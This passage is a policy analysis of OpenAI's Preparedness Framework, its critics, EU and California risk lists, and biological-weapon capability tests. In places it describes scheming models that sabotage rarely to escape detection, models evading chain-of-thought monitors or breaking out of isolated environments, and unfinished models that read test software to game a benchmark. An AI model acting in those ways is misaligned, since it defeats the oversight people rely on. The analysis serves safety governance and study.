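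Periodic review could add a new danger to the framework once someone had identified it. How well this works depends on how much time passes between the discovery of a danger and the harm. OpenAI promised only to "potentially" update the framework after each yearly review, so a review that changed nothing would keep the promise. It didn't promise to publish the outcome either, so outsiders who see the same three categories as in April 2025 cannot tell whether OpenAI reviewed them and kept them or didn't review them.

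The best of these answers is OpenAI's work outside the framework. When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, it tested them for hallucinations, bias, deception and scheming, among other things, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge. Posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from October and early November 2026 cover detecting misaligned models, a new way to track and stop AI workloads, and an updated Model Spec.

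Some of OpenAI's newer protections also work without a list of harms. In its November 2026 account of managing frontier risk, OpenAI describes training its frontier models with no live internet access, isolating them from the underlying computers, and monitoring all internal use that involves tools. A model that cannot reach the internet cannot cause harm through it, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. But the new monitoring uses a lot of computing power, with an overhead that Constantin puts at about 20 percent. OpenAI also added these protections more than a year after version 2, in response to an attack, and the five criteria did not require them.

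OpenAI has since moved closer to Mowshowitz's view of very capable systems. It argued in its essay proposing industry-wide limits that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants the first of the proposed thresholds to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Such a limit would apply even if nobody could name the harm. OpenAI did not present the essay as a reply to critics of the criteria.

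### A rule or a permission

Version 2 contains two sentences about how OpenAI chooses its categories, and they don't quite agree. In the first, if a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, OpenAI "may decide to monitor it" as a Tracked or a Research Category, so it has a choice even after concluding that the risk is real. In the second, OpenAI treats a capability as tracked "if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria", which reads like a rule that any capability meeting the criteria must be tracked.

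OpenAI does not publish a score, or even a yes or no, for any risk on each of the five criteria. Its explanations for the changes from the beta vary in how much they reveal:

- AI self-improvement, it writes, presents a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". This addresses three criteria by name, and OpenAI mentions severe consequences and its evaluations in passing.
- Nuclear weapons are hard to study outside a classified setting, which bears on whether the risk is measurable.
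- Persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", but OpenAI doesn't say which of the five they fail, though it points to its definition of severe harm.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework does not go through the five criteria for either biological and chemical weapons or cybersecurity, both of which OpenAI kept from the beta version.

Whether an outcome meets the criteria, especially "net new", depends heavily on how OpenAI describes it. If OpenAI published that description and its verdict on each criterion, outsiders could dispute both. They cannot tell from the final list alone whether OpenAI reached it by applying the criteria or chose it first and found reasons afterwards. Nothing shows that OpenAI did the latter, but version 2 gives outsiders no way to check.

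OpenAI does have procedures for accountability. It documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and the group's recommendations, or report suspected violations. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for deploying the model. These procedures mostly cover decisions about capabilities already on the list, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. They don't require OpenAI to explain to anyone outside the company why a capability isn't on the list.

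The CEO or a delegate makes the final decisions, and Mowshowitz concludes that leadership can do what it wants and rewrite the framework when it gets in the way. He credits OpenAI for being open about this. He would prefer that the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each have a veto over releases and training. This is also how he reconciles the two complaints, since OpenAI could use more judgment about vague dangers if several groups had to agree before it went ahead.

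The board can already reverse a decision, but critics doubt that it would. Mowshowitz and Coggins et al. both cite November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO and he returned within days.

### Stein-Perlman's mixed verdict

Stein-Perlman finds version 2 clearer than the beta but thinks it commits OpenAI to little. He likes how it connects tests to protections, and he likes the conditions OpenAI must meet before relaxing its safeguards in response to a competitor's recklessness. He also welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the beta covered in one sentence.

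His main complaint is that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk could apply to any dangerous capability at any level, so it gives almost no indication of what would be enough. OpenAI also lists several ways to show that a misaligned model cannot cause severe harm and allows itself to rely on "one or more" of them. Some of these depend on how a model behaves in tests or how earlier models behaved in use.

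Stein-Perlman thinks such observations can't provide strong evidence against scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works against its developers. The model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that testers never see one. Suppose it sabotages one task in a million. Testers who watch 10,000 tasks have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but customers who give it 100 million tasks can expect about 100 acts of sabotage.

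He sees a similar gap in the capability tests. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas deciding whether to release the model requires an upper bound. One remedy would be a safety buffer to allow for what better tests or better supporting software might reveal, but OpenAI doesn't mention one.

Stein-Perlman calls the new wording on outside scrutiny weaker than the beta's but more honest, because he says OpenAI had ignored its earlier promise of independent audits. This weakens the complaint about discretion a little, since firmer wording did not bind the company either. He does not expect the SAG, the board's safety committee or the full board to successfully oppose a leadership decision.

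OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that discretion can also make a company more cautious than its policy requires. OpenAI has paused training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It says the September pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. Yet the same discretion lets a company carry on, and customers and governments would have more reason to rely on a pause if they knew in advance what would trigger one.

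### The affordance analysis

Coggins and colleagues tried to assess the wording of version 2 more systematically. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature sorted into 24 groups, and checked which groups OpenAI had prioritized.

They then applied a theory of affordances, which describes what an object makes possible, for whom and in what circumstances. A football, for example, makes a game possible only for people who find it, can play and want to. Their version of the theory classifies how strongly an object steers people toward or away from an action. An object may demand or refuse an action, leaving people no choice. It may more weakly request, encourage or discourage the action, or simply allow it. The researchers used these categories to sort passages of the framework by how they steer OpenAI's leadership, the SAG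 and the board's safety committee.

| Force of the framework | Risk groups, out of 24 | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests evaluation of some risks in the group | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities |
| Requests research on some risks in the group | 3 | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; competition between developers |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 | Fraud and manipulation; loss of privacy; environmental harm; risks from several AI systems interacting |

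One study of the framework concluded that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of risks and requires none, because the CEO can bypass the evaluations. According to the study, the framework also encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the CEO to release more dangerous ones, especially if competitors do so. The only prohibition the study found applies to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which cannot block a decision by the leadership.

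The count of 3 in 24 is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The repository includes risks such as unequal performance across groups of users, which matter but which OpenAI never meant to cover in a policy about risks that could kill thousands of people. The count also gives every group of risks the same weight, so it doesn't show whether the three groups contain most of the catastrophic risk or very little of it.

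The finding about "medium" capabilities is the weakest. The researchers infer it from OpenAI's decision to drop the low and medium levels, and from its release of o1, an earlier model it had rated medium for some risks. But the beta already permitted the release of medium-risk models. Removing the label kept that permission and added no encouragement, so "allows" would fit better on the paper's own scale.

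The finding about the CEO is well supported because it follows directly from OpenAI's wording. The researchers' argument that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file" is too broad, because a statute is also only a text. A statute can compel a company because courts and regulators enforce it, while version 2 provides for no outside enforcer. The claim that Altman co-led the board's safety committee in 2025 also needs caution, since it rests on OpenAI's 2024 notice of the committee's founding.

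Coggins and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation. They analyzed what the text permits and did not test how OpenAI behaves. Their title is therefore accurate if "guarantee" means that someone could hold OpenAI to its promises against its CEO's wishes, but the paper doesn't show that OpenAI fails to carry them out.

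### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Engadget summarized the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

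OpenAI denies the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), who had published the newspaper's account in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without first asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

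The two accounts disagree only on whether a Preparedness team still exists as a unit. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Constantin notes that nobody disputes this. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which also draws on the Financial Times, reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, is staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, had recently left.

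Neither account describes a breach of version 2, which does not mention a Preparedness team. It makes the leadership responsible for providing the resources to carry out the framework but does not specify how the work should be organized. Mowshowitz had wanted this team to hold one of his four proposed vetoes, but it would be a poor check on the leadership if the leadership could reorganize it at will.

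Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. This could matter for dangers that combine several capabilities, such as a model that can both hack and act for long periods without direction. Jain may well provide that overview, since all three leaders report to her. But they cover only the three Tracked Categories, and the spokesperson named no leader for the Research Categories or for dangers on neither list.

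## Risk categories fixed by law instead of by a test

Under version 2, OpenAI decides whether a risk meets the five criteria. A government can instead name the risks itself and require every developer of advanced models to deal with them. These risks stay on the list even if a company thinks the harm would be slow, repairable or impossible to measure. The EU and California both drew up lists in 2025, and OpenAI now works under both.

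### The EU's four specified risks

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks that come specifically from the capabilities of such models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The definition is broad and singles out no particular danger. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) supplied a list in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign the chapter must always assess four "specified" risks:

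- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. A model could put such weapons within reach of less skilled attackers, or make an attack more damaging.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and self-improvement.
- Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Here too the concern is that a model would admit more attackers or increase the damage.
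- Harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. It could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

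Samwald and colleagues explain in general terms how they chose the four risks. They considered the kinds of harm the Act is meant to prevent, the characteristics that make a risk systemic, the features of models that could cause it, and the approaches taken internationally. They don't publish a separate verdict on each risk, so an outsider can't trace how they decided to include manipulation any better than how OpenAI decided to remove it from its list.

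Speed and irreversibility count for less in the Code than in version 2. Whether a risk "can materialise rapidly" and whether it is hard to reverse are two of the Code's six "contributing" characteristics, which strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic but are not essential. A slow, repairable harm fails OpenAI's fifth criterion but could still be a systemic risk in the EU.

The Code differs most from version 2 over measurement. OpenAI asks whether it can measure a risk before it agrees to track it, while a signatory of the Code must take on the four specified risks and then work out how to measure them. For each of the four, the Code requires a developer to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. A developer may use different criteria only for other systemic risks it has identified itself, and only if tiers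 don't suit them.

Some provisions soften this demand. Developers must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but the estimate can be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". The text also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are too poor for a full assessment. Developers must also add a safety margin in case their tests have understated a model's abilities, a kind of buffer that Stein-Perlman found missing from version 2.

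Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, starting from examples that range from major accidents to loss of privacy and the concentration of power, and their tests must include open-ended searches for unexpected behavior. These requirements are closer than anything in version 2 to the search for "unknown unknowns" that OpenAI dropped. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must fix it before going ahead, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. The developer gives the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework, but the public may get only a summary.

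### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

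- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Taken literally, California's definition covers fewer cyberattacks than version 2, which covers malicious users as well as models acting alone. If a gang closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, a human would be supervising the model, so the attack would fall outside the second item. California also doesn't list manipulation, although its definition of theft includes theft by false pretense. A model could therefore qualify if it tricked people out of more than a billion dollars in a single incident without human oversight.

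The legislators explained in findings at the start of the Act that they were concerned about both malicious use and malfunction, such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They relied on the Governor's report on frontier AI policy and on testimony at legislative hearings. They also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

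The findings don't explain why the line falls at 50 people. The figure was 100 in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and a later Assembly analysis gives the final figure of 50. Legislators halved the number without changing the billion-dollar alternative, which suggests they chose a workable line without using a formula.

Parts of the definition resemble OpenAI's criteria. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This exclusion is a narrower version of "net new". The "single incident" condition partly covers "instantaneous", because it leaves out harm that accumulates over many separate events. But the Act has no equivalent of "measurable".

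Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties if they don't. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI. The law specifies the risks, but each company still writes its own thresholds for when a model has become dangerous.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

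OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet both sets of requirements. In California it is the framework the Act requires, and in the EU it is the public summary of a fuller document. It has the same four categories as the EU Code: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Much of the process carries over from version 2, including the holistic risk assessment, the automated tests before deployment and the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

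The new document is harder for OpenAI to change quietly, because the company has to publish material changes within 30 days and justify them. OpenAI also reviews the document at least once a year. For EU purposes, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risks.

OpenAI designated this document as its framework under California law, so the legal duty to comply appears to apply to it and not to the Preparedness Framework. The document doesn't include the five criteria, so OpenAI could probably rewrite them, or apply them differently, without breaching that duty. However, the Act also forbids false or misleading statements about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

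### How large a harm counts

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework classifies a risk as systemic if it is foreseeable and material and involves a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. If version 2's floor is again read as 2,000 people killed or gravely injured, or $200 billion in losses, the new floor is about 40 times lower for people (2,000 ÷ 50) and 200 times lower for money ($200 billion ÷ $1 billion). The new floor equates one death with $20 million, compared with $100 million per casualty in version 2.

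A chemical attack that killed 60 people would therefore meet the new floor and fall far short of the old one. But some harms that meet version 2's floor miss the new figures:

- An attack that gravely injured 3,000 people and killed nobody would meet version 2's floor. It would also meet California's, which counts serious injuries, but OpenAI's new figure counts only deaths.
- The 20,000 thefts of $10 million each, which might meet version 2's floor, would miss the new one unless OpenAI treated them as a single incident.

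OpenAI may still assess harms like these, because it introduces its figures with the word "including" and says it means to cover California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. The EU Code sets no numerical minimum.

OpenAI lowered the amount of harm that matters, but so far it doesn't seem to have lowered the level of capability at which it expects a model to cause that harm. The highest tier for cyber offense repeats, almost word for word, the Critical threshold that OpenAI quoted in August 2026 when it warned about Astra. The upper two tiers for CBRN follow the High and Critical thresholds for biology, with the same comparison to the tools of 2021.

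### The legal categories set against version 2

The laws divide the subject differently from version 2, so some of the categories need splitting before anyone can compare them.

| Category in law | EU Code | California | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Status under version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specified, within CBRN | Named | Three | Tracked Category |
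| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Specified, within CBRN | Named | None of their own | Research Category |
| Cyberattacks | Specified | Named, if no human meaningfully oversees the model | Three | Tracked Category |
| Harmful manipulation | Specified | Not named | None | Outside the framework |
| Loss of control through self-improvement | Specified, within loss of control | Not named separately | Three | Tracked Category |
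| Loss of control through autonomy, self-copying or deception | Specified, within loss of control | Named, as evading control | Three, exploratory | Research Categories |
| Serious crimes by a model acting alone | Not named separately | Named | Covered by loss of control | No exact match; long-range autonomy, a Research Category, is closest |

On paper, the law adds a good deal. It brings back manipulation a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It also requires assessment of nuclear weapons and several forms of loss of control, which were previously areas of study.

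OpenAI has written very little about manipulation, however. It calls its approach "exploratory" and gives no tiers, while the other three categories each have a table of them. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm for those three but says it is in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. Its definition mentions influence operations and election interference but not the targeting of powerful individuals, which Samwald and colleagues include. On its own, the published text does not meet the Code's requirement for measurable tiers for all four specified risks. The fuller document that OpenAI prepared for the EU may contain tiers for manipulation, though it would be odd for OpenAI to have finished them and still describe its approach as exploratory in public.

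OpenAI has a table of risk tiers for loss of control, but it calls these tiers exploratory too, except for the risks related to self-improvement. At Tier 1, a model does complex tasks less well than human experts and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping human control.

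Each tier combines general skill with stealth, and OpenAI doesn't explain where it would put a model that writes excellent software but hides its actions badly. Tier 3 is also hard to test for, because if testers see no evasion, the model might be harmless or it might be too good at hiding. They can partly get around this by ordering the model to hide something and checking whether the monitors catch it, but this measures the model's ability to hide things, not its tendency to do so.

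### Naming a risk that nobody can yet measure

The thin entries can be read in two ways. One reading is that the law worked. Critics had asked OpenAI to write thresholds for its Research Categories before it knew how to measure them, and OpenAI has now roughly done so for loss of control, in a document it wrote to satisfy regulators. Outsiders can criticize rough tiers, and researchers can test them. The other reading is that the law produced a heading with nothing usable under it. The "measurable" criterion is meant to exclude such categories, which might also reassure people that someone is managing the risk.

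For manipulation, the second reading describes the current situation better. OpenAI has a serious argument for leaving out the tiers, which is that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. A test can show how persuasive a model is, but an influence operation also depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and whom they target, some of which a company can see only once the model is in use. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun. The Code requires both evaluation before release and monitoring afterward.

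OpenAI also attributes its exploratory approach to the "nascency" of manipulation as a risk area, which is less convincing. It had tracked persuasion in the beta two and a half years earlier and defined four levels of risk, so it had earlier work to build on, though those levels may have been poor. A company that tracks only measurable risks also has less reason to develop the missing measurements. OpenAI promised to do that work for its Research Categories, but persuasion isn't one of them, so the EU Code requires work on manipulation that version 2 doesn't.

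The case for naming loss of control has become stronger since May. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that it evaluates, during training and before deployment, "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments and reach the internet, to test whether the barriers hold. These tests bear directly on whether people can keep control of a model. But OpenAI adopted them after the Hugging Face attack, so they are poor evidence that the legal category prompted the work.

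California's law gives companies a reason to promise little, because it penalizes them for breaking their own frameworks. If a company describes a category as exploratory, the Attorney General has almost nothing to enforce. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework that builds on the states' laws, and the Institute for Security and Technology names California's Act among those the national framework would codify. If Congress copied California's list unchanged, the federal list would also omit manipulation, and OpenAI's obligation to assess it would still come from Europe.

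## Biological and chemical weapons: new compared with what, and measured how

The EU and California name biological and chemical weapons in their lists of AI risks. Under version 2, these weapons belong on OpenAI's list only if they meet all five criteria, and OpenAI never explains in one place how they do. Most of the case is easy to reconstruct, but it takes judgment to decide whether the risk is new, since people made such weapons long before AI, and whether it can be measured, since nobody can test a model by having it help someone make one.

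### What High and Critical mean here

The category covers a model's ability to speed up biological and chemical research and open it to more people, including by giving expert advice on laboratory work. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would give them. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". It expects that a model at this level would make terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known kinds of weapons more likely and more frequent.

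A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to those in the top class of a US government ranking. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer or produce a threat from start to finish without a human. OpenAI writes that if many people could create a new threat of this severity, millions could die and society would have few defenses.

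These definitions leave out an expert who uses a model to produce a known threat. OpenAI noticed the gap within three months. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, describes a fuller threat model with two pathways, one for the novice of the High threshold and one for the expert working with known threats. OpenAI built safeguards against such experts before the launch, although version 2 doesn't mention them. It also worked with outside specialists to map the steps an attacker would have to complete and identify those that can't be skipped and where AI would help most. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which gives OpenAI time to notice.

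### The category against the five criteria

| Criterion | What OpenAI writes in version 2 | What it leaves the reader to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Who would attack, what help the model would give, and five broad stages from idea to release | The detailed causal steps, which it described in July 2025 |
| Measurable | A short description of its biological tests | That the tests closely track the danger, and that they also serve for chemical weapons |
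| Severe | Millions of deaths, for the Critical threshold | That a novice with a known weapon could kill or gravely injure thousands |
| Net new | A comparison with the tools of 2021, inside the High threshold | That novices could not do the same with those tools |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | "Few available societal safeguards", for the Critical threshold | The whole argument for known weapons |

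The strongest statements about severity and remedies concern the Critical threshold, while the 2021 comparison appears only under High. Since a single risk has to meet all five criteria, OpenAI can't use the severity of a new pandemic to justify tracking the risk from a novice with a known weapon.

The argument for tracking AI help to novices can still be completed fairly easily. A chemical attack injures people at once. A biological attack may take days or weeks to cause harm, so if the disease is treatable, meeting the last criterion depends on whether doctors could recognize it and treat thousands of people in time. Version 2 does not discuss this.

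### New compared with what

Governments ran biological and chemical weapons programs for much of the twentieth century, and terrorists have used both kinds of weapon. OpenAI's claim that the risk is net new must therefore depend on who can carry out an attack or how many people can.

The choice of comparison therefore determines how dangerous a new model appears. In an invented example, 1,000 novices try to make a known weapon. Ten would succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 with today's internet but no AI, 25 with last year's best AI model and 30 with a new one. The new model triples the number who succeed compared with 2021, but raises it by half compared with today's internet and by only a fifth compared with last year's model. A developer could use accurate figures to describe the same model as a major new danger or a minor improvement.

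OpenAI chose the comparison that makes the increase look largest. For this category it also fixed the baseline at 2021, a year used only as an example in the general criterion. Improvements in ordinary tools since then therefore count toward the difference, even though no AI model caused them. The phrase "unlimited access" slightly reduces the difference, because it means the novice is assumed to have every tool that existed in 2021, whether or not a real novice would have found or afforded it.

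The drawback of this choice is that nobody can observe the baseline any more. Researchers can block chatbots, but they can't restore the web of 2021 or recruit people who have learned nothing from it since, so the comparison relies more on estimates each year.

### Measured how

OpenAI cannot count how many novices build a weapon with a model's help, so it tests models for skills that it thinks novices lack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with OpenAI's most capable model at the time, proposes that one of the main obstacles is learning to work in a laboratory. This includes troubleshooting and "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. Four tests of these abilities inform the High rating, each with an indicative threshold that OpenAI set from the scores of human experts.

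| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

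Astra passes three of the four, but only when refusals are counted as correct answers, as in the last column. OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous questions, and a refusal would otherwise look like ignorance. The adjusted score is an upper limit on what the model knows. On the tacit knowledge test, the adjustment changes a fail into a comfortable pass.

GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October for approved biology laboratories, shows how much the refusals matter. It has the same weights as Astra but refuses less, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains. It refused 9.4 percent of the questions on the tacit knowledge test, compared with Astra's 29.2 percent. Its unadjusted score was 78.3 percent, or 47 questions out of 60, one short of the threshold. Its adjusted score was 85 percent, lower than Astra's 90, probably because it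 got some of the questions that Astra had refused wrong, although a difference of three questions could be chance.

The result also depends on which expert baseline OpenAI uses. For three of the tests, it uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. For tacit knowledge, it uses the answer that experts most often gave to each question, which is a higher standard. An 80th-percentile threshold for that test would be about 63 percent, which every model OpenAI compared in July 2025 had already passed.

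SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before its release and got mixed results. It did not count questions that a model refused to answer. According to OpenAI, Astra had the highest score that SecureBio had seen on a test of practical virology. On a test of rare expert knowledge, Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 67.6 percent. Infobae reports that OpenAI first gave Astra's score as 61.6 percent and later corrected it to 59.2 percent, because Astra had been able to search the web and the models it was compared with had not.

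These tests compare a model with experts and include no novices. The High threshold instead compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. To apply the test results to that threshold, OpenAI has to assume that a novice will be able to use the knowledge the model provides.

Because biological threats could be more severe, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and treats their results as indicators for the whole category, including chemical weapons. This also assumes that a model's skill in virology predicts its skill in chemistry. The greater severity is a good reason to spend more effort on biology, but it isn't evidence for that assumption. The eight tests listed under "Biological and Chemical" in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) are all biological. Relying on biological tests has probably done little harm so far, since a High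 rating for biology requires OpenAI to guard against both kinds of weapon. But it would miss the chemical risk from a model that was strong in chemistry and weak in biology.

### A trial with real novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public attempt to test novices directly, which took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without technical instruction, on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers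 that developers use to block dangerous questions.

On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four people succeeded with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

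AI may still help despite this result. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With the numbers they got, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The pooled estimate is more informative, and it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

The trial complicates "net new" because five novices completed the core tasks without any AI. They had their materials supplied and did the tasks separately, so they were a long way from making a weapon, but their success suggests that a model would mainly increase the number of novices who succeed at work that a few can already do. This fits OpenAI's threat model of more frequent attacks. The size of the increase therefore matters a great deal, but version 2 doesn't specify how large an increase is "meaningful", so it's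 unclear whether a factor of 1.4 would qualify.

The other complication is that the control group used the internet of 2025, with AI tools blocked. OpenAI's baseline also excludes frontier AI, but it assumes the tools available in 2021. If online videos, databases and manuals improved in those four years, the control group had more help than a novice would have had in 2021, and the factor of 1.4 is too low for a comparison with OpenAI's baseline. The error may be small, because both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and YouTube already had many laboratory demonstrations in 2021.

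Hong and colleagues also offer reasons why models that outscore experts on written tests might help novices so little. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. On the one task where the researchers could compare participants by how much they used AI, those who used it more did no better.

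The results don't give an upper limit on the danger. Participants could not study outside their sessions, as a determined attacker would, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case. The models they tested are also more than a year older than Astra. But a real attacker would have to find materials and set up a laboratory, and the participants did not.

### Treating a model as High without proof

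OpenAI began applying its High rating without waiting for evidence of this kind. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 17 July, three weeks after Hong and colleagues had started their trial, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. It was the company's first product to receive that rating for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

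OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that its previous models had already been close to High, and that several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over the threshold. A fixed baseline is meant to catch this kind of gradual increase.

The evidence at the time was stronger for trained people than for novices. OpenAI asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields by cutting days of research to minutes. But they thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. They worried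 most about a resourceful, persistent novice.

Because of the rating, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed guidance on research that could be used for good or harm. It ran automatic monitors on all the agent's traffic and used human reviewers to help find and ban dangerous users. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the main monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous content. For the first time, OpenAI based its case for a model's safety on the safeguards instead of the model's limitations.

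OpenAI then began to apply this precaution routinely. It rated gpt-5-thinking, a model from August 2025, as High in nearly the same words. In September 2026, it concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that further laboratory studies with human participants might change this conclusion. It gave GPT-Rosalind-6 the same rating in October. OpenAI had already extended the reasoning to cybersecurity in August, when it warned about Astra.

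OpenAI had a different basis for deciding that Astra was below Critical in biology. It ran four tests of biological design, in which the model predicts, for example, how a change to a protein will alter its function. Astra fell short of the threshold on each test. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It had just retired two older tests. In one of them, some unfinished versions of its models had used a name in the test's software to work out how many correct answers to look for.

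This conclusion is less secure than it looks because OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score doesn't strictly rule out a capability. The four tests also concern the design of something new, and don't measure whether a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known threat without human help, which is the other way to reach Critical.

### Whether the category is measurable

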